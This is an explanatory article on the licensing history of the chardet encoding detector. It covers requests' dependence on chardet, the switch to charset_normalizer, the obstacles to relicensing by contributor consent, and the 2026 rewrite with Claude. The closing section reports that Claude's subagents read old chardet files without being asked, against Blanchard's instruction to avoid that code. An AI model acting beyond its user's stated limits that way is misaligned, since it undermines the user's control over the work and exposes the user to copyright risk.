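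Reitz had reached much the same conclusion before the discussion began. The project's official position was that requests was too important to go into the standard library. *Python, Requests, & The Standard Library* (Reitz, 2013) gives the same argument and the same count of 42 million downloads, so the page probably describes the 2015 talk under the wrong year. That version also gives independence and quick releases as the deciding reasons, and lists chardet as a strong candidate for inclusion.

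On the other side, Thomas Wouters pointed out that some companies don't want to install third-party packages at all, so their programmers can use only what comes with Python. Coghlan replied that requests was a partial exception, because Python already came with pip and pip contained requests. Through pip, most new installations of Python also included a copy of chardet under the LGPL, although the standard library could not accept it.

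The licence would have become a problem if the other objections had disappeared. Requests needed chardet, but the Foundation's rule left no way to include it. The developers would have had to make the detector optional or find another one, as the requests maintainers did six years later for different reasons.

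## How did requests come to depend on chardet, and how did it stop?

Requests began using chardet in January 2012 and stopped requiring it on Python 3 in July 2021. For about five of those years, requests shipped a copy of the detector inside its own package. From May 2017, pip downloaded chardet separately.

### A copy inside requests

The release history in Requests' *Community Updates* first mentions chardet under version 0.10.0, dated 21 January 2012. That version introduced `Response.text`, which gives a program the server's reply as text instead of bytes. Chardet was still optional, but if it was available, requests would guess the encoding of any reply that didn't state one.

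Requests 0.13.2, from June 2012, came with the announcement "Zero dependencies (once again)!" The maintainers had probably copied chardet into the package by then, as they had done with urllib3 in November 2011. The copies went into the `requests/packages` folder. A notice included with Requests gives easier installation as the reason for the copying and lists chardet under the LGPL, version 2.1 or later.

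Python 3 made this harder because it treats text and bytes differently from Python 2. Chardet had a separate version for each, but requests supported both. Ian Cordasco, a programmer who has helped maintain both requests and chardet, combined the two versions into a single library called charade. He explains in *charade* that he did this "to help out requests" and anyone else with the same problem. He started from the last available copy of Pilgrim's source for Python 3, since Pilgrim had taken his sites offline a year earlier. According to piwheels' *charade*, a list of the library's releases, version 1.0.0 came out on 2 December 2012. Requests 1.0.0 included it 15 days later.

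Charade was based on Pilgrim's port, so it was still under the LGPL. Requests switched to the Apache 2.0 licence in the same release, so a package labelled as permissive contained a copyleft library. The LGPL allows this, but anyone who distributed requests also distributed charade. Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, kept a copy of requests, including charade, in one of its tools. The notice naming Netscape and Pilgrim was still in that copy, two folders below the top of requests.

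Linux distributions generally prefer one shared copy of each library, so that they only have to apply a security fix once. Their packagers often removed the copies bundled in requests. A CentOS patch of more than 10,000 lines, dated 4 October 2013, deletes charade and urllib3 from the package.

Charade later merged with chardet, and requests 2.2.0 went back to chardet on 9 January 2014. The licence stayed the same throughout.

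### A separate package from 2017

The maintainers stopped copying libraries into requests with version 2.16.0, released on 26 May 2017. The whole release note reads "Unvendor ALL the things!" Chardet, urllib3 and the other copied libraries became ordinary dependencies. The change broke programs that imported urllib3 through the `requests/packages` folder, so the maintainers published three more releases the next day to restore the old import paths.

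After 2.16.0, the requests project no longer distributed chardet, so the LGPL's conditions on distribution no longer applied to its new releases. They still applied to a company that bundled requests into a product. Requests needed chardet to run, so the company had to ship both, but it could at least update or replace chardet without editing requests.

Chardet also became easier to notice. Before 2017, a list of installed packages showed requests but not the detector inside it. Afterwards, the list showed chardet separately, with its own licence. The Azure user in 2018 and Allura's developers in 2021 both found it by checking the installed packages, and would probably have missed a copy inside requests. The 2017 change meant that requests distributed less LGPL code, but it may also have prompted some of the complaints about chardet's licence.

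The separate package also made version conflicts possible. Requests had used its own private copy of chardet, but now it needed chardet 3.0.2 or later to be installed, so a developer could not easily combine it with a library that needed an older version.

### Where requests used chardet

By 2021, requests called chardet in one place, the property `apparent_encoding`. Its single line of code passes a reply's bytes to `chardet.detect` and returns the encoding that chardet rates most likely. `Response.text` uses this property only if neither the header nor requests' ISO-8859-1 rule supplies an encoding. When a program asks for JSON, requests first checks whether the bytes look like UTF-8, UTF-16 or UTF-32, and falls back on `Response.text` if that fails.

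Even so, a program that never guessed an encoding could not leave chardet out. Requests imported it at startup, and the import failed if chardet was missing, so the Azure user had to put a dummy module in its place.

### Pull request 5797

By April 2021, Ash Berlin-Taylor, a developer of Apache Airflow, had opened pull request 5797 on requests, proposing a change to its code for the maintainers to accept or reject. Apache's policy motivated the proposal, but Berlin-Taylor justified it by the doubt about single-file binaries, not by any problem for requests itself.

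A developer known on GitHub as Ousret wrote charset_normalizer, the proposed replacement, which uses a different method from chardet's. According to its FAQ, the library looks for noise in the decoded text and compares the order of the most frequent characters with the order in known languages, instead of training a model for each encoding. For example, decoding a Russian windows-1251 page as ISO-8859-1 gives long runs of accented Western letters, which should count as noise. The library can test any encoding that Python supports.

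Charset_normalizer also has a `detect` function that imitates chardet's, so the change to requests could be small. The new code tries to import chardet. If that fails, it imports charset_normalizer under the name `chardet`, so the line in `apparent_encoding` works as before. Berlin-Taylor kept chardet as the first choice to limit the effect on existing users, and called this an "escape hatch" in case charset_normalizer turned out to be worse.

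#### The maintainers' objections

The requests maintainers at first declined. In uranusjr's thread on pip, Jarek Potiuk reported on 10 May that they had cited a feature freeze, a rule that a mature project accepts fixes but no new features. Potiuk hoped they would reconsider if enough projects asked. As a fallback, he offered to organise a separate version of requests for the Apache projects.

The maintainers had good reason to be careful about replacing the detector. If the old and new detectors return different encodings for the same page, a program can start producing different text after an upgrade, with no error message and no change to its own code.

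Cordasco also thought it strange for such a central library to require a little-known one. A user who agreed gave figures in a later GitHub issue, which Lightrun's *Make chardet/charset_normalizer optional?* reproduces. Requests had about 45,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow, and charset_normalizer had 132. Charset_normalizer also had only two contributors, so it could easily have lost its maintainers. Pilgrim's sudden departure from chardet showed that this risk was realistic.

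#### Tests and fixes

Berlin-Taylor reported that the two libraries agreed in every case he tried, but described the tests as "non-exhaustive". The day after Potiuk's comment on the feature freeze, another programmer, da1910 (2021), published *Test script to compare chardet and charset_normalizer* for a larger comparison. The script takes a list of web addresses and uses requests and both detectors.

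Potiuk's 2021 check of about 33,000 websites covered the most popular sites in 80 countries. A list of mostly American sites would have contained few pages in the older Asian and Cyrillic encodings.

The sample included much more than requests normally sends to a detector. Because of the ISO-8859-1 rule, most responses without a declared encoding would probably never have reached the detector unless the programmer asked for `apparent_encoding` directly. A test on web pages also can't show how well a detector handles the very short or unusual files that programs fetch from other servers.

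On 4 June, Potiuk wrote that the group had run tests, fixed several problems the maintainers had pointed out, and was close to convincing them. As a result of this work, charset_normalizer no longer needed any other libraries. That made it simpler to adopt, because each dependency would have brought its own licence and maintainers. Requests then required version 2.0 of charset_normalizer, so the fixes probably went into that version.

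The maintainers merged the pull request in time for requests 2.26.0, and the Apache projects no longer needed a separate version.

### What requests 2.26.0 changed

Requests 2.26.0 came out on 13 July 2021. The release note gives the purpose as removing "license ambiguity for projects bundling requests". Which detector a program used now depended on its Python version and on what else was on the computer:

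| Installation | Detector that requests used |
|---|---|
| Python 3, without chardet | charset_normalizer |
| Python 3, with chardet already present | chardet |
| Python 3, with the optional extra | chardet |
| Python 2 | chardet, still required |

An extra is an optional set of dependencies that a user can request by name. This one let people choose to keep the old detector. Berlin-Taylor called it `requests[lgpl]` in the description of the change, but its final name was `requests[use_chardet_on_py3]`.

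*Everything to know about Requests v2.26.0*, a post by a urllib3 developer, described the licence as harmless for almost all users. According to the post, the LGPL caused a problem only when a developer packed a program into a static bundle, because users could then no longer replace chardet. That is roughly right, though the LGPL permits such a bundle on certain conditions.

The preference for chardet avoided sudden changes for existing users, but it had two drawbacks. A program could give different results on two computers with the same version of requests if an unrelated library had installed chardet on only one of them. And a developer who upgraded requests to get rid of the LGPL code might still ship it, because the tool that packed the single-file binary could find the import and include chardet if it was installed on the build computer. To avoid this, the developer had to build the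 program in an environment without chardet.

The change also left a small bug in the old import paths. A loop was supposed to make chardet's modules available under `requests.packages`, but it gave all of them the same name, `requests.packages.chardet`. Each module replaced the one before it, so a program that imported from this path could get one of the detector's internal modules instead of the detector.

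Requests dropped Python 2.7 in version 2.28.0, on 9 June 2022. The commit *Remove Python 2 mention on chardet behavior* records that the maintainers had also deleted the chardet requirement for Python 2. No version of requests released since has required chardet.

### Complaints and differences in detection

In the GitHub issue about charset_normalizer's popularity, the user also pointed out that the extra installed both detectors. Anyone who wanted only chardet still got charset_normalizer, because a Python extra can add dependencies but can't remove the standard ones. The user proposed making both libraries optional. Requests would first try to read the text as UTF-8. If that failed and no detector was present, it would give a warning and fall back on a fixed encoding.

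Cordasco wanted to go further and remove `apparent_encoding`, so that requests would need neither library. Some programs relied on it, so the removal had to wait for a major release, in which users expect breaking changes. The property was still there in 2024, when the maintainers next changed how it worked, and requests was still in its 2.x series in May 2026.

The two detectors sometimes disagree. Developers of Unstructured, a library that extracts text from documents, later made the same switch and had to change a test. In Unstructured's *chore*, the developer reports that charset_normalizer misidentified the encoding of a file with about ten characters, and suspects that the file was too short. The developer replaced it with a slightly longer one. Any statistical detector has trouble with so little text, but this one small case shows that charset_normalizer was not an exact substitute.

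Chardet's own developers published a larger comparison, using 2,179 test files. By their changelog's figures, chardet 7.0.0 identified 96.8% of the files correctly, chardet 6.0.0 identified 94.5%, and charset_normalizer identified 89.1%. Chardet 6.0.0 therefore identified about 118 more files correctly than charset_normalizer.

These figures favour chardet, because the files come from its own test collection, which its developers use to find and fix errors. They also describe the 2026 versions, not the 2021 ones. Still, they make it hard to accept the 2.26.0 post's claim that the tests had ensured better speed and accuracy "in every case". Charset_normalizer was probably somewhat worse on rare encodings, but it was good enough for the pages that requests usually handles, and no source shows widespread failures after the switch.

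Hrončok (2022) had maintained chardet for the Linux distribution Fedora because requests needed it, and gave up the package on 25 June 2022 as a result of the switch. Another packager took it over because several other programs still used it. In the same discussion, someone asked whether there was any reason to stop using chardet apart from Apache's rule against LGPL dependencies. Berlin-Taylor's concern about single-file programs applied outside Apache too, but probably no one would have put so much work into the change without the Apache projects.

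### Detection becomes optional in 2024

Pip still contained chardet in 2024, almost three years after its maintainers had treated the licence question as settled. They could leave it there because requests still worked with chardet. Pip's *Vendor charset-normalizer instead of chardet* initially proposed replacing chardet, but Nate Prewitt, a requests maintainer, suggested removing both libraries. A pip maintainer agreed that pip didn't need to guess encodings anywhere.

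Requests did not allow this yet, because it would not load without at least one detector. In May 2024, *Allow optional char detection dependencies in post-packaging* (nateprewitt, 2024) proposed lifting that restriction for people who repackage requests. Nateprewitt expected the change to make pip 24.1.0 about 2 MB smaller and stop it from loading a library it didn't use. Cordasco merged the proposal within a day or so.

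Requests 2.32.0, released on 20 May 2024, included the change. If neither detector is present, `apparent_encoding` and `Response.text` now use UTF-8 wherever they would otherwise have guessed. This resembles the 2021 proposal, but it affects only people who remove the detector themselves, because an ordinary pip installation still includes charset_normalizer.

For a repackager who doesn't need detection, this is the simplest way to avoid questions about a detector's licence. The proposal's stated aims were to reduce size and loading time, and it doesn't mention the LGPL. Without detection, though, a web scraper that received an unlabelled Shift_JIS file would get garbled text, because requests would read the file as UTF-8. A detector might have recognised the Japanese.

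Version 2.32.0 kept the old order and looked for chardet before charset_normalizer. One commenter on the proposal argued for the reverse, so that requests would first try the library it requires. That would also have made results more consistent between computers. The release notes up to version 2.34.2, from May 2026, don't mention such a change.

### Requests and chardet 7

When Blanchard released chardet 7.0.0 on 2 March 2026, new versions of requests had not required chardet on Python 3 for more than four and a half years, so the rewrite did not free requests from the LGPL. Accounts that describe chardet in 2026 as a required dependency of requests, or that present the new licence as a solution for requests, get the order of events wrong.

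Chardet's download figures can mislead, because many of the downloads happen when people install other libraries that need chardet. Some may come from old projects that keep requests at version 2.25 or earlier, since pip still has to install chardet for those versions.

Requests can still use the new chardet. When requests loads, it compares the installed detector's version with a range the maintainers have approved, and prints a warning if the version is outside that range. The maintainers have raised the upper limit several times. In June 2022, for example, they accepted chardet 5 after Prewitt ran some checks and found that the results matched earlier benchmarks (Requests, 2022).

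On the day of chardet 7's release, Blanchard himself wrote a one-line patch that raised the limit in requests to allow any chardet version below 8. The patch lists Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author, and McGregor (2026) later adapted it for a system that builds Linux for devices. The requests maintainers merged Blanchard's patch, and the project's 2026 configuration file has the same limit for the optional extra.

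Older versions of requests still print a compatibility warning about newer versions of chardet, but use the installed chardet anyway. McGregor noted that requests 2.32 warned about chardet 6.0 and above "Not for any real reason", but because those versions didn't exist when the requests maintainers set the limit. The warning is unrelated to the licence.

The extra now has a different effect from the one Berlin-Taylor intended. In 2021, it installed an LGPL library for users who had knowingly chosen one. Today, it normally installs the newest chardet below version 8, which in October 2026 was 7.7.0. Blanchard (2026), in *chardet 7.7.0*, describes that version as a rewrite under the 0BSD licence, but Pilgrim disputes the licence. A user who wants an older chardet, whose LGPL terms nobody disputes, has to ask pip for a version below 7.

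Speed is now a weaker reason to choose one detector over the other. According to its changelog, chardet 7.0.0 is 7.5 times as fast as charset_normalizer. In a later benchmark by chardet's developers, chardet was only 1.2 times as fast, processing 2,641 files a second against 2,250 for charset_normalizer 3.5.1. Either difference will hardly affect programs that only fetch well-labelled pages.

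## Why could the maintainers not relicense chardet by asking its contributors?

The maintainers would have needed permission from Pilgrim, who had disappeared, and from whoever now owned Netscape's copyright. Netscape and Pilgrim had written the foundation of chardet, so their code was hard to replace. Other projects have relicensed with the agreement of hundreds of people, far more than ever worked on chardet, but the contributors they couldn't find had mostly written small pieces that somebody else could replace.

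### The consent rule

Viseur and Robles (2015), in *First Results About Motivation and Impact of License Changes*, collected 24 open-source projects that changed their licences and found two ways of doing it. Either one organisation owns the copyright in all the code and decides alone, or the people in charge get agreement from every contributor. Qt changed its licence the first way, because its developers worked for a company that owned the code, and Nokia could put Qt under the LGPL after buying that company.

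A project can prepare for a later licence change by asking outside contributors to sign a copyright assignment or a contributor agreement. An assignment transfers ownership to the project. A contributor agreement usually leaves ownership unchanged but can let the project choose another licence, as Python's does.

Chardet apparently had neither. *You never actually own a project*, a 2026 blog post from a company that supports users of the PostgreSQL database, says so outright but gives no evidence. The claim is very likely true, because Blanchard would have gained more than anyone from such an agreement and doesn't mention one in his account of the rewrite.

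Google's *Authorship in Open Source*, a guide to the American law, says that a programmer who submits a change through GitHub without a separate agreement publishes it under the project's existing licence. Chardet's maintainers therefore received each patch under the LGPL and had the same rights in it as any other user.

Relicensing a project takes more than the agreement of most contributors. When the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, discussed a new licence in 2017, one participant thought the matter was settled because most people were happy with it. *License change agreement* (Meissner, 2017) quotes a message in which Otto Moerbeek disagreed. He wrote that each author or their legal representative had to allow the change explicitly, and that a project couldn't treat silence as consent.

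The maintainers would not need every contributor's consent, though. Copyright requires a little creativity, so someone who only corrected a spelling mistake probably holds no copyright in the program. A copyright holder's consent also matters only while some of their code is still in the program.

### Who owned what

The copyright record that Debian keeps for chardet names six holders for the library's code:

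| Holder | Years in the record | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Netscape | 1998, 2001, 2005 | The original C++ detector |
| Mozilla Foundation | 2003 | Probably later changes to the C++ detector |
| Mark Pilgrim | 2006–2008 | The port to Python |
| Erik Rose | 2012 | The command-line tool |
| Ian Cordasco | 2012–2013 | Charade, which ran on both Python 2 and Python 3 |
| Dan Blanchard | 2013–2022 | Maintenance and new features |

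The list omits Shy Shalom, although Pilgrim's own notice credits Shalom with some of the original C code. It also omits the people who sent in patches over the years, dozens of them according to *You never actually own a project*. Their share was small in at least one important file. In the main module of version 6.0.0, Blanchard attributes 510 of the 567 lines to himself, 32 to Pilgrim and 25 to everyone else.

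A maintainer asking for consent would also have had to check whether any of these people had written their code at work and needed an employer's approval.

### Pilgrim's departure and his successors

When Pilgrim left the internet in October 2011, he deleted chardet's repository, the public archive of its code and history. Other programmers had copies, and the LGPL allowed them to continue the project without asking him, but it did not give them any ownership of his code.

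Accounts of who took over chardet, and when, don't quite agree. Willison credits Blanchard with every release since version 1.1 in July 2012. Blanchard claims every release since 2.3, and writes that he took over in 2012 after merging charade back into chardet. The merger probably happened later, since charade was first released in December 2012 and reached version 1.0.3 before the two projects joined. An older copy of Debian's record, on Launchpad, names Cordasco as chardet's contact, with packaging dates up to 2014. Most likely, several people shared the work for a year or two and Blanchard gradually took it over.

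By the end, Blanchard was nearly the only contributor. Kladaric counts almost 700 commits (saved sets of changes) by Blanchard against 48 by the next most active person, and reports that the other two members of the team had stopped contributing by 2017 at the latest. Blanchard owned what he had written, but this work gave him no rights in Pilgrim's code.

Someone may have been able to reach Pilgrim. Cordasco called him "completely unreachable" in 2021, but no account describes a serious search. In 2011 a blogger who went looking for him soon reported that he was fine. When he reappeared in 2026, the archivist Jason Scott vouched for his identity. Some people probably knew how to get a message to him all along, though he might not have answered, since he had gone to some trouble to be left alone.

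### What Netscape and Mozilla would have had to agree to

Pilgrim could not have relicensed chardet under MIT on his own, because he had no right to offer Netscape's work on those terms. AOL bought Netscape in 1999 and has itself changed hands several times since. Someone would have had to find out which company now held the copyright in the 2001 detector, then persuade its lawyers to spend time on a free Python library.

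The Mozilla Foundation could perhaps have released Netscape's part of the detector under MIT, if the detector's files were once under the Netscape Public License. Much of the browser's code was originally under that licence, which let Netscape release it on other terms. Mozilla explains in its relicensing FAQ that it inherited this right when the Foundation was created, and that it could relicense such code "under a license of its choice".

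That condition is very uncertain, because the bug report about the files' missing licence doesn't record which licence Li then gave them. It is also doubtful whether the right survived after Mozilla used it to put the files under its three licences. The right also covered only Netscape's code. Outsiders who contributed after September 2001 had to accept relicensing, but only under Mozilla's three licences, all of which are copyleft.

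Mozilla might well have agreed to a relicensing request in 2021, though nobody seems to have made one. It turned down the MIT licence in 2001 because it wanted people to share their changes, but it later released chardetng, its new detector, under a choice of Apache 2.0 and MIT.

A more modest option was to add the MPL as a licence for chardet. This would not have needed permission from Netscape or Mozilla, which had already offered their code under the MPL, but it would still have needed agreement from Pilgrim and the later contributors. Apache would then have accepted chardet as a required dependency, although the library still could not have entered Python's standard library.

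### The test files

Chardet's source also includes a large collection of sample texts for testing. According to Debian, the project gathered them over the years "from random places", and most have no detailed copyright information. Debian's packagers remove two from their copy, a Hebrew web page and a file that seems to come from one of Pilgrim's own sites. Chardet's issue tracker has two complaints about the collection.

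These sample texts were the least serious obstacle. Nobody could have got permission from all their owners, many of whom have probably never heard of chardet, but the library doesn't need the samples to detect an encoding, so the maintainers could have relicensed it without them.

### Unable or unwilling?

In May 2021, in the discussion uranusjr had started on pip's tracker, Potiuk wrote that chardet's maintainers had "refused to change the licence several times". Cordasco called this a gross misrepresentation. He replied, "We literally - under the terms of the LGPL license - can not change it," and said the maintainers weren't keeping the licence out of ideology.

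Blanchard was just as direct that year, in a comment that Corbet reprints: "Believe me, if we could, I would." His claim is credible because he had raised the idea of a new licence in 2014 and wanted chardet in the standard library.

Cordasco's explanation was partly wrong. He remembered Mozilla's code as LGPL only, and thought Pilgrim had chosen that licence because so much of chardet, particularly the statistical tables, came from Mozilla. The mistake didn't affect his conclusion, because Mozilla's other two licences wouldn't have permitted MIT either. He ended by writing that the legal tangles were "too deep for anyone to be bothered to deal with". It sounds as if the maintainers had looked at the size of the job and decided against it, rather than asked everyone and failed, which was reasonable for volunteers with other work to do.

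### Could they have done without consent?

#### The words "or any later version"

Chardet's licence notice lets users choose a later version of the LGPL. The Free Software Foundation writes those versions, so in principle it could change the terms for every program with this wording without asking the authors.

In 2008 the Free Software Foundation let Wikipedia move to a Creative Commons licence by adding a clause to a new version of its documentation licence. But Wikipedia's new licence was also copyleft, and the Foundation promises in the LGPL that new versions will be "similar in spirit" to the old one. A new LGPL as permissive as the MIT licence would break that promise. Version 3 of the LGPL, the only later version so far, is stricter than 2.1 in some respects.

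#### One owner acting for all

Under American law, some works have joint authors, who own the whole work together. The University of California's *Joint authorship and collective works* states that each joint author may, without asking the rest, give other people non-exclusive permission to use the work, but must share any profits. An MIT licence is non-exclusive, so if chardet were a joint work and Blanchard one of its authors, he could apparently have put all of it under MIT on his own.

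Chardet is almost certainly not a joint work. In a joint work, each author must intend, when writing their part, to merge it with the others into a single whole. Google's guide warns that this is hard to show for an open-source project, where people often work years apart and may never speak to each other. Netscape's engineers published a C++ browser component in 2001. They can't have meant to write a Python library with Blanchard, who got involved more than ten years later.

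Joint authorship is also hard to prove in court. The leading case in Google's guide is *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), about the film *Malcolm X*. Jefri Aalmuhammed, a consultant on Islam, had evidence that he rewrote dialogue, created at least two scenes and directed actors on the set. A federal appeals court accepted that his contribution was substantial but held that he wasn't an author of the film, because he hadn't been in charge of the whole. Blanchard has a stronger claim than Aalmuhammed because he was in charge of chardet's later versions. That doesn't help him with the earlier versions, because the author of a derivative work gets copyright only in what they added.

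Chestek (2018), in *A Theory of Joint Authorship for Free and Open Source Software Projects*, argues that many such projects could nevertheless count as joint works. Her theory would not have allowed chardet's maintainers to relicense it. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, a joint author can offer the work on more permissive terms without the others' consent, unless they have all agreed otherwise. Chestek considers an open-source licence to be such an agreement, and an author who broke it would be liable to the others.

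The rule also doesn't apply in every country. In the United Kingdom, as Wikimedia Commons' *Joint authorship* notes, every joint owner has to consent to a licence. The maintainers of a library that people install all over the world can't rely on a power that only some countries recognise.

#### An owner nobody can find

Lawyers call a work an orphan when nobody can identify or find its owner. Some countries permit limited uses of such works, but American law has no general exception for them. Congress considered bills on orphan works in 2006 and 2008 but enacted neither.

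Jean-Baptiste Kempf led the relicensing of the VLC media player. The last part of his three-part *How to properly(?) relicense a large open source project* lists several arguments he could fall back on if he had made a mistake. One is that, under French law, a court would probably treat the contributors he couldn't find much like authors of orphan works. Another is that French law might regard VLC as a collective work under the direction of VideoLAN, the non-profit behind it. But he never relied on either argument for code whose authors hadn't answered, and he left that code under the old licence.

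Chardet would have been a poor candidate for this treatment because the port's author was known and alive. He reappeared two days after chardet was first released under a different licence.

Waiting for the copyright to expire would not have worked either. Copyright generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, and a detector for the encodings of the 1990s will be of little use by the time Pilgrim's runs out. In her article on the dispute, Meeker calls this term far too long for software and points out that the rights of the first generation of open-source programmers will pass to heirs who may not care about open source, or may dislike it.

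#### Replacing the old code bit by bit

The most promising way round was to rewrite the parts whose owners hadn't agreed, until none of their code was left. Projects do this regularly, though usually for a few leftovers. Chardet seemed to be moving in this direction by itself, as new code replaced old. Blanchard used `git blame` to count how many lines still had Pilgrim's name on them:

| Version | Lines attributed to Pilgrim |
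|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7,188 |
| Charade 1.0.0 | 2,999 |
| 3.0.0 | 1,282 |
| 6.0.0 | 1,207 |

By 6.0.0, the last version before the rewrite, about 17% of the original number of Pilgrim's lines remained. Most of the decline came early, and the count fell by only 75 between 3.0.0 and 6.0.0, so ordinary maintenance would have taken a very long time to remove the rest.

The counts also overstate the change. If Blanchard renamed a variable in one of Pilgrim's lines, `git blame` credited the line to Blanchard, even though the line still did the same thing. Blanchard adds that the plain form of the command, which he used for the old versions, doesn't follow code from one file to another and so undercounts Pilgrim's lines.

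Counting an author's lines can be misleading. Charade had fewer than half as many of Pilgrim's lines as chardet 1.0, but Cordasco had adapted Pilgrim's program to Python 3 rather than replaced it. Blanchard also compared successive versions with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores names and layout. Charade 1.0.0 was 82% similar to the chardet release before it. Each chardet release after 1.0, up to that one, was more than 93% similar to its predecessor.

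The counts also omit Netscape's share, and they don't measure design, which copyright can cover too. Someone who replaces one of chardet's probers has to give the new one the same methods and the same kind of result so that it fits the old system. After enough replacements, every line might be new while Mozilla's arrangement of classes remained.

Kempf ran into the same weakness when he listed VLC's authors. He used `git blame` with options that track moved and copied code. He then searched the full history for people whose ideas remained in the code but whose lines others had changed too much for the command to match, a problem he called the "authorship leak". He also searched commit messages and files for names, because some authors had no commits under their own names.

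Blanchard says version 6.0.0, whose detection code came largely unchanged from 5.2.0, is still a derivative work and under the LGPL. He doesn't claim that gradual replacement had worked.

### Projects that did get consent

Three well-known projects changed their licences by tracking down their contributors:

| Project | Change | Period | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | To the choice of MPL, GPL or LGPL | 2001–2006 | About 300 replies |
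| VLC | GPL to LGPL, for the engine and most playback modules | Finished in 2011 and 2012 | About 150 developers for the engine, 300 for the modules |
| OpenSSL | Its own licence to Apache 2.0 | 2015–2018 | About 400 contributors |

Mozilla could relicense Netscape's code without asking anyone. For the rest, it wrote to individuals and companies for permission. More than 99% of those who replied agreed, according to Mozilla's *Have You Seen These Hackers?*, a page that asked the public to help find missing contributors. The page lists 24 people as found, of whom 18 were tracked down by somebody else and six came forward themselves. Two were still missing. Makoto Kato had fixed a problem with Unicode conversion, and the searchers had ruled out more than a dozen possible addresses for him. Someone who went by "Uncle George" had contributed a single fix for Linux on one type of processor.

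Viseur and Robles report that about a dozen confirmations were still missing at the end, and that Mozilla rewrote or removed the affected code. Hecker (2006), in *mozilla foundation activities week ending 20060331*, announced the final changes for Firefox and Thunderbird, four and a half years after the new policy began. The process took all this work even though Mozilla was asking contributors for a fairly small concession, since they had already accepted copyleft and the new terms kept it.

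VLC had no copyright assignment either, so its authors had kept all their rights. About a quarter of Kempf's first emails bounced, another quarter brought agreement within days, and half got no answer. Second and third emails raised the share of agreements to about half. To reach the others, Kempf asked their friends and bosses and looked them up on social networks and in phone books. He lists going to their workplaces among the "clearly bad" methods. Many of those who answered said they didn't mind which licence he used as long as it was open source. He also needed approval from several employers, including the BBC.

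VideoLAN's *VLC engine relicensed to LGPL* (2011) records that one well-known developer of the engine refused to answer and the others rewrote his code. The playback modules followed in November 2012, though VideoLAN's *VLC playback modules relicensed to LGPL* (2012) notes that some minor modules kept their existing licence. Two weeks before that announcement, Kempf (2012) told VLC's developers that he had more than 250 agreements and that only two of the missing people still mattered. Where an author was missing, Kempf could delete the code, rewrite it or move it to a separate file under the GPL.

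**OpenSSL** had the most contributors to find. Slashdot's *After 20 Years, OpenSSL Will Change To Apache License 2.0* reported 400 contributors and 31,000 commits. The project set up a website where people could search for their names and request the email about the change, according to OpenSSL's *Licensing Update* (2017). Its old licence was permissive, but it required a credit in advertisements and barred anyone from changing the terms for any public version of the code. Only the copyright holders could waive such a clause. The project got their permission through a contributor agreement and finished by December 2018, according to Meeker's *OpenSSL Moves to Apache 2.0 Software License* (2018).

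Chardet's list of contributors was short compared with any of these, and one determined person could probably have contacted most of them in a few weeks. But one reader of Kempf's posts commented that he had failed to relicense a manual with only ten contributors. How much the missing people wrote matters more than how many contributors there are. Kempf had the support of the 32 most active contributors, who had made over 91% of VLC's commits, so he lost only a few modules because of people who refused or didn't reply. If Blanchard had collected every signature except Pilgrim's and Netscape's, he would still have had to replace the detector itself.

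### Would Pilgrim have agreed?

In March 2026 Pilgrim wrote that the maintainers had no right to relicense chardet and "respectfully" insisted that they go back to the original licence. He may also have refused if they had found him and asked earlier, but his objection in 2026 does not prove it.

His objection is evidence for that. He asked for the LGPL back, when he could have settled his part of the dispute by complaining about the method and consenting anyway. He also called chardet "a Free Software success story", and supporters of copyleft tend to prefer the term "free software" to "open source".

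But Pilgrim was reacting to a release published under his project's name by people who claimed they didn't need his permission. He might have responded differently to a polite request by email in 2014 that explained the problem with the standard library. Kempf needed only a few emails or a phone call to win over the old VLC contributors who had doubts. Pilgrim had also given chardet's manual permissive terms when the choice was entirely his. He might have turned down MIT but accepted the MPL as an extra option, which would have been enough for Apache.

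Pilgrim's position in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how he would have answered in 2014 or 2021. By then the maintainers had long treated the question as settled, and there is no sign that anyone had ever asked him.

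## Did the rewrite of March 2026 free chardet from the LGPL?

The rewrite probably did free chardet from the LGPL under American law, though no court has considered the question. The LGPL covers chardet's old code and anything based on it. If version 7 is neither a copy nor a derivative work of that code, Blanchard needed no permission from Pilgrim, Netscape or anyone else, just as IBM needed none from Netscape for its own detector. But if it contains any protected part of the old code, the LGPL still applies, and only the copyright holders can change that.

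### Five days with Claude

Blanchard wanted to fix chardet's speed as well as its licence. Version 6.0.0, released eight days before the rewrite, added 38 languages, and each language required more probers to run over the same text. Speed fell from 55 files a second in version 5.2.0 to 11 in version 6.0.0.

Blanchard typed a list of requirements on his phone. The new program had to keep the name chardet and the public API (the functions that other programs call), be fast and accurate, and not be based on GPL or LGPL code. Claude began in an empty repository, with instructions not to look at the existing chardet code. Blanchard directed the design and reviewed the results but did not write the code by hand. The work took five days, and he thinks it would have taken him months alone.

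Blanchard also says he used Claude because, after more than a decade of work on the old code, he expected people to doubt that anything he wrote himself was independent of it.

Blanchard modelled the process on a clean room, in which one team studies the old program and writes a specification, and a second team, which has never seen the old code, writes the new program from that specification. Compaq used this method in 1982 to make a computer compatible with IBM's. Blanchard calls his process an approximation, because he wrote the specification and Claude wrote the code, and both already knew chardet.

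### What Claude knew and what it read

Claude's training data included chardet's source code. When Blanchard asked it to describe the library from memory, it explained the two tables behind each state machine and correctly said that the bytes C4 E3 produce an error in UTF-8. But it left out three probers, got a confidence formula wrong, and made up names for states that have only numbers. It also said the GB2312 machine ends in ITS ME after 你, when in Mozilla's table it returns to START.

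Blanchard concludes that Claude could not reliably reproduce the source code. Claude's mistakes support him on the exact wording, although he had asked for a description rather than code. But copyright can also cover a program's structure, and Claude recalled much of chardet's.

Old code that Claude read during the work was a greater risk, because a model can copy text far more exactly when the text is part of its current input. On the first day, Blanchard refused two attempts by a subagent, a helper process that Claude had started, to look through his local copy of chardet. Claude later read these files:

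| Old file | Why Claude read it | What it used |
|---|---|---|
| `charsets.py` | Blanchard told it to | The era that each encoding belongs to |
| `create_language_model.py` and `languages.py` | Blanchard told it to | Character substitutions and the encodings used for each language |
| `__init__.py` | It needed the function parameters for a speed comparison that Blanchard had requested | Parameter names, types and defaults |
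| `universaldetector.py`, and `__init__.py` again | Subagents fetched them without being asked | A threshold of 0.20, a table of encoding names, and default settings |

In his summary, Blanchard mentions three sessions in which subagents read old code despite his instructions. His detailed log lists five sessions involving old files, most of them at his own request. Both accounts contradict his first reply to Pilgrim, quoted by Corbet, that he had started "with no access to the old source tree".

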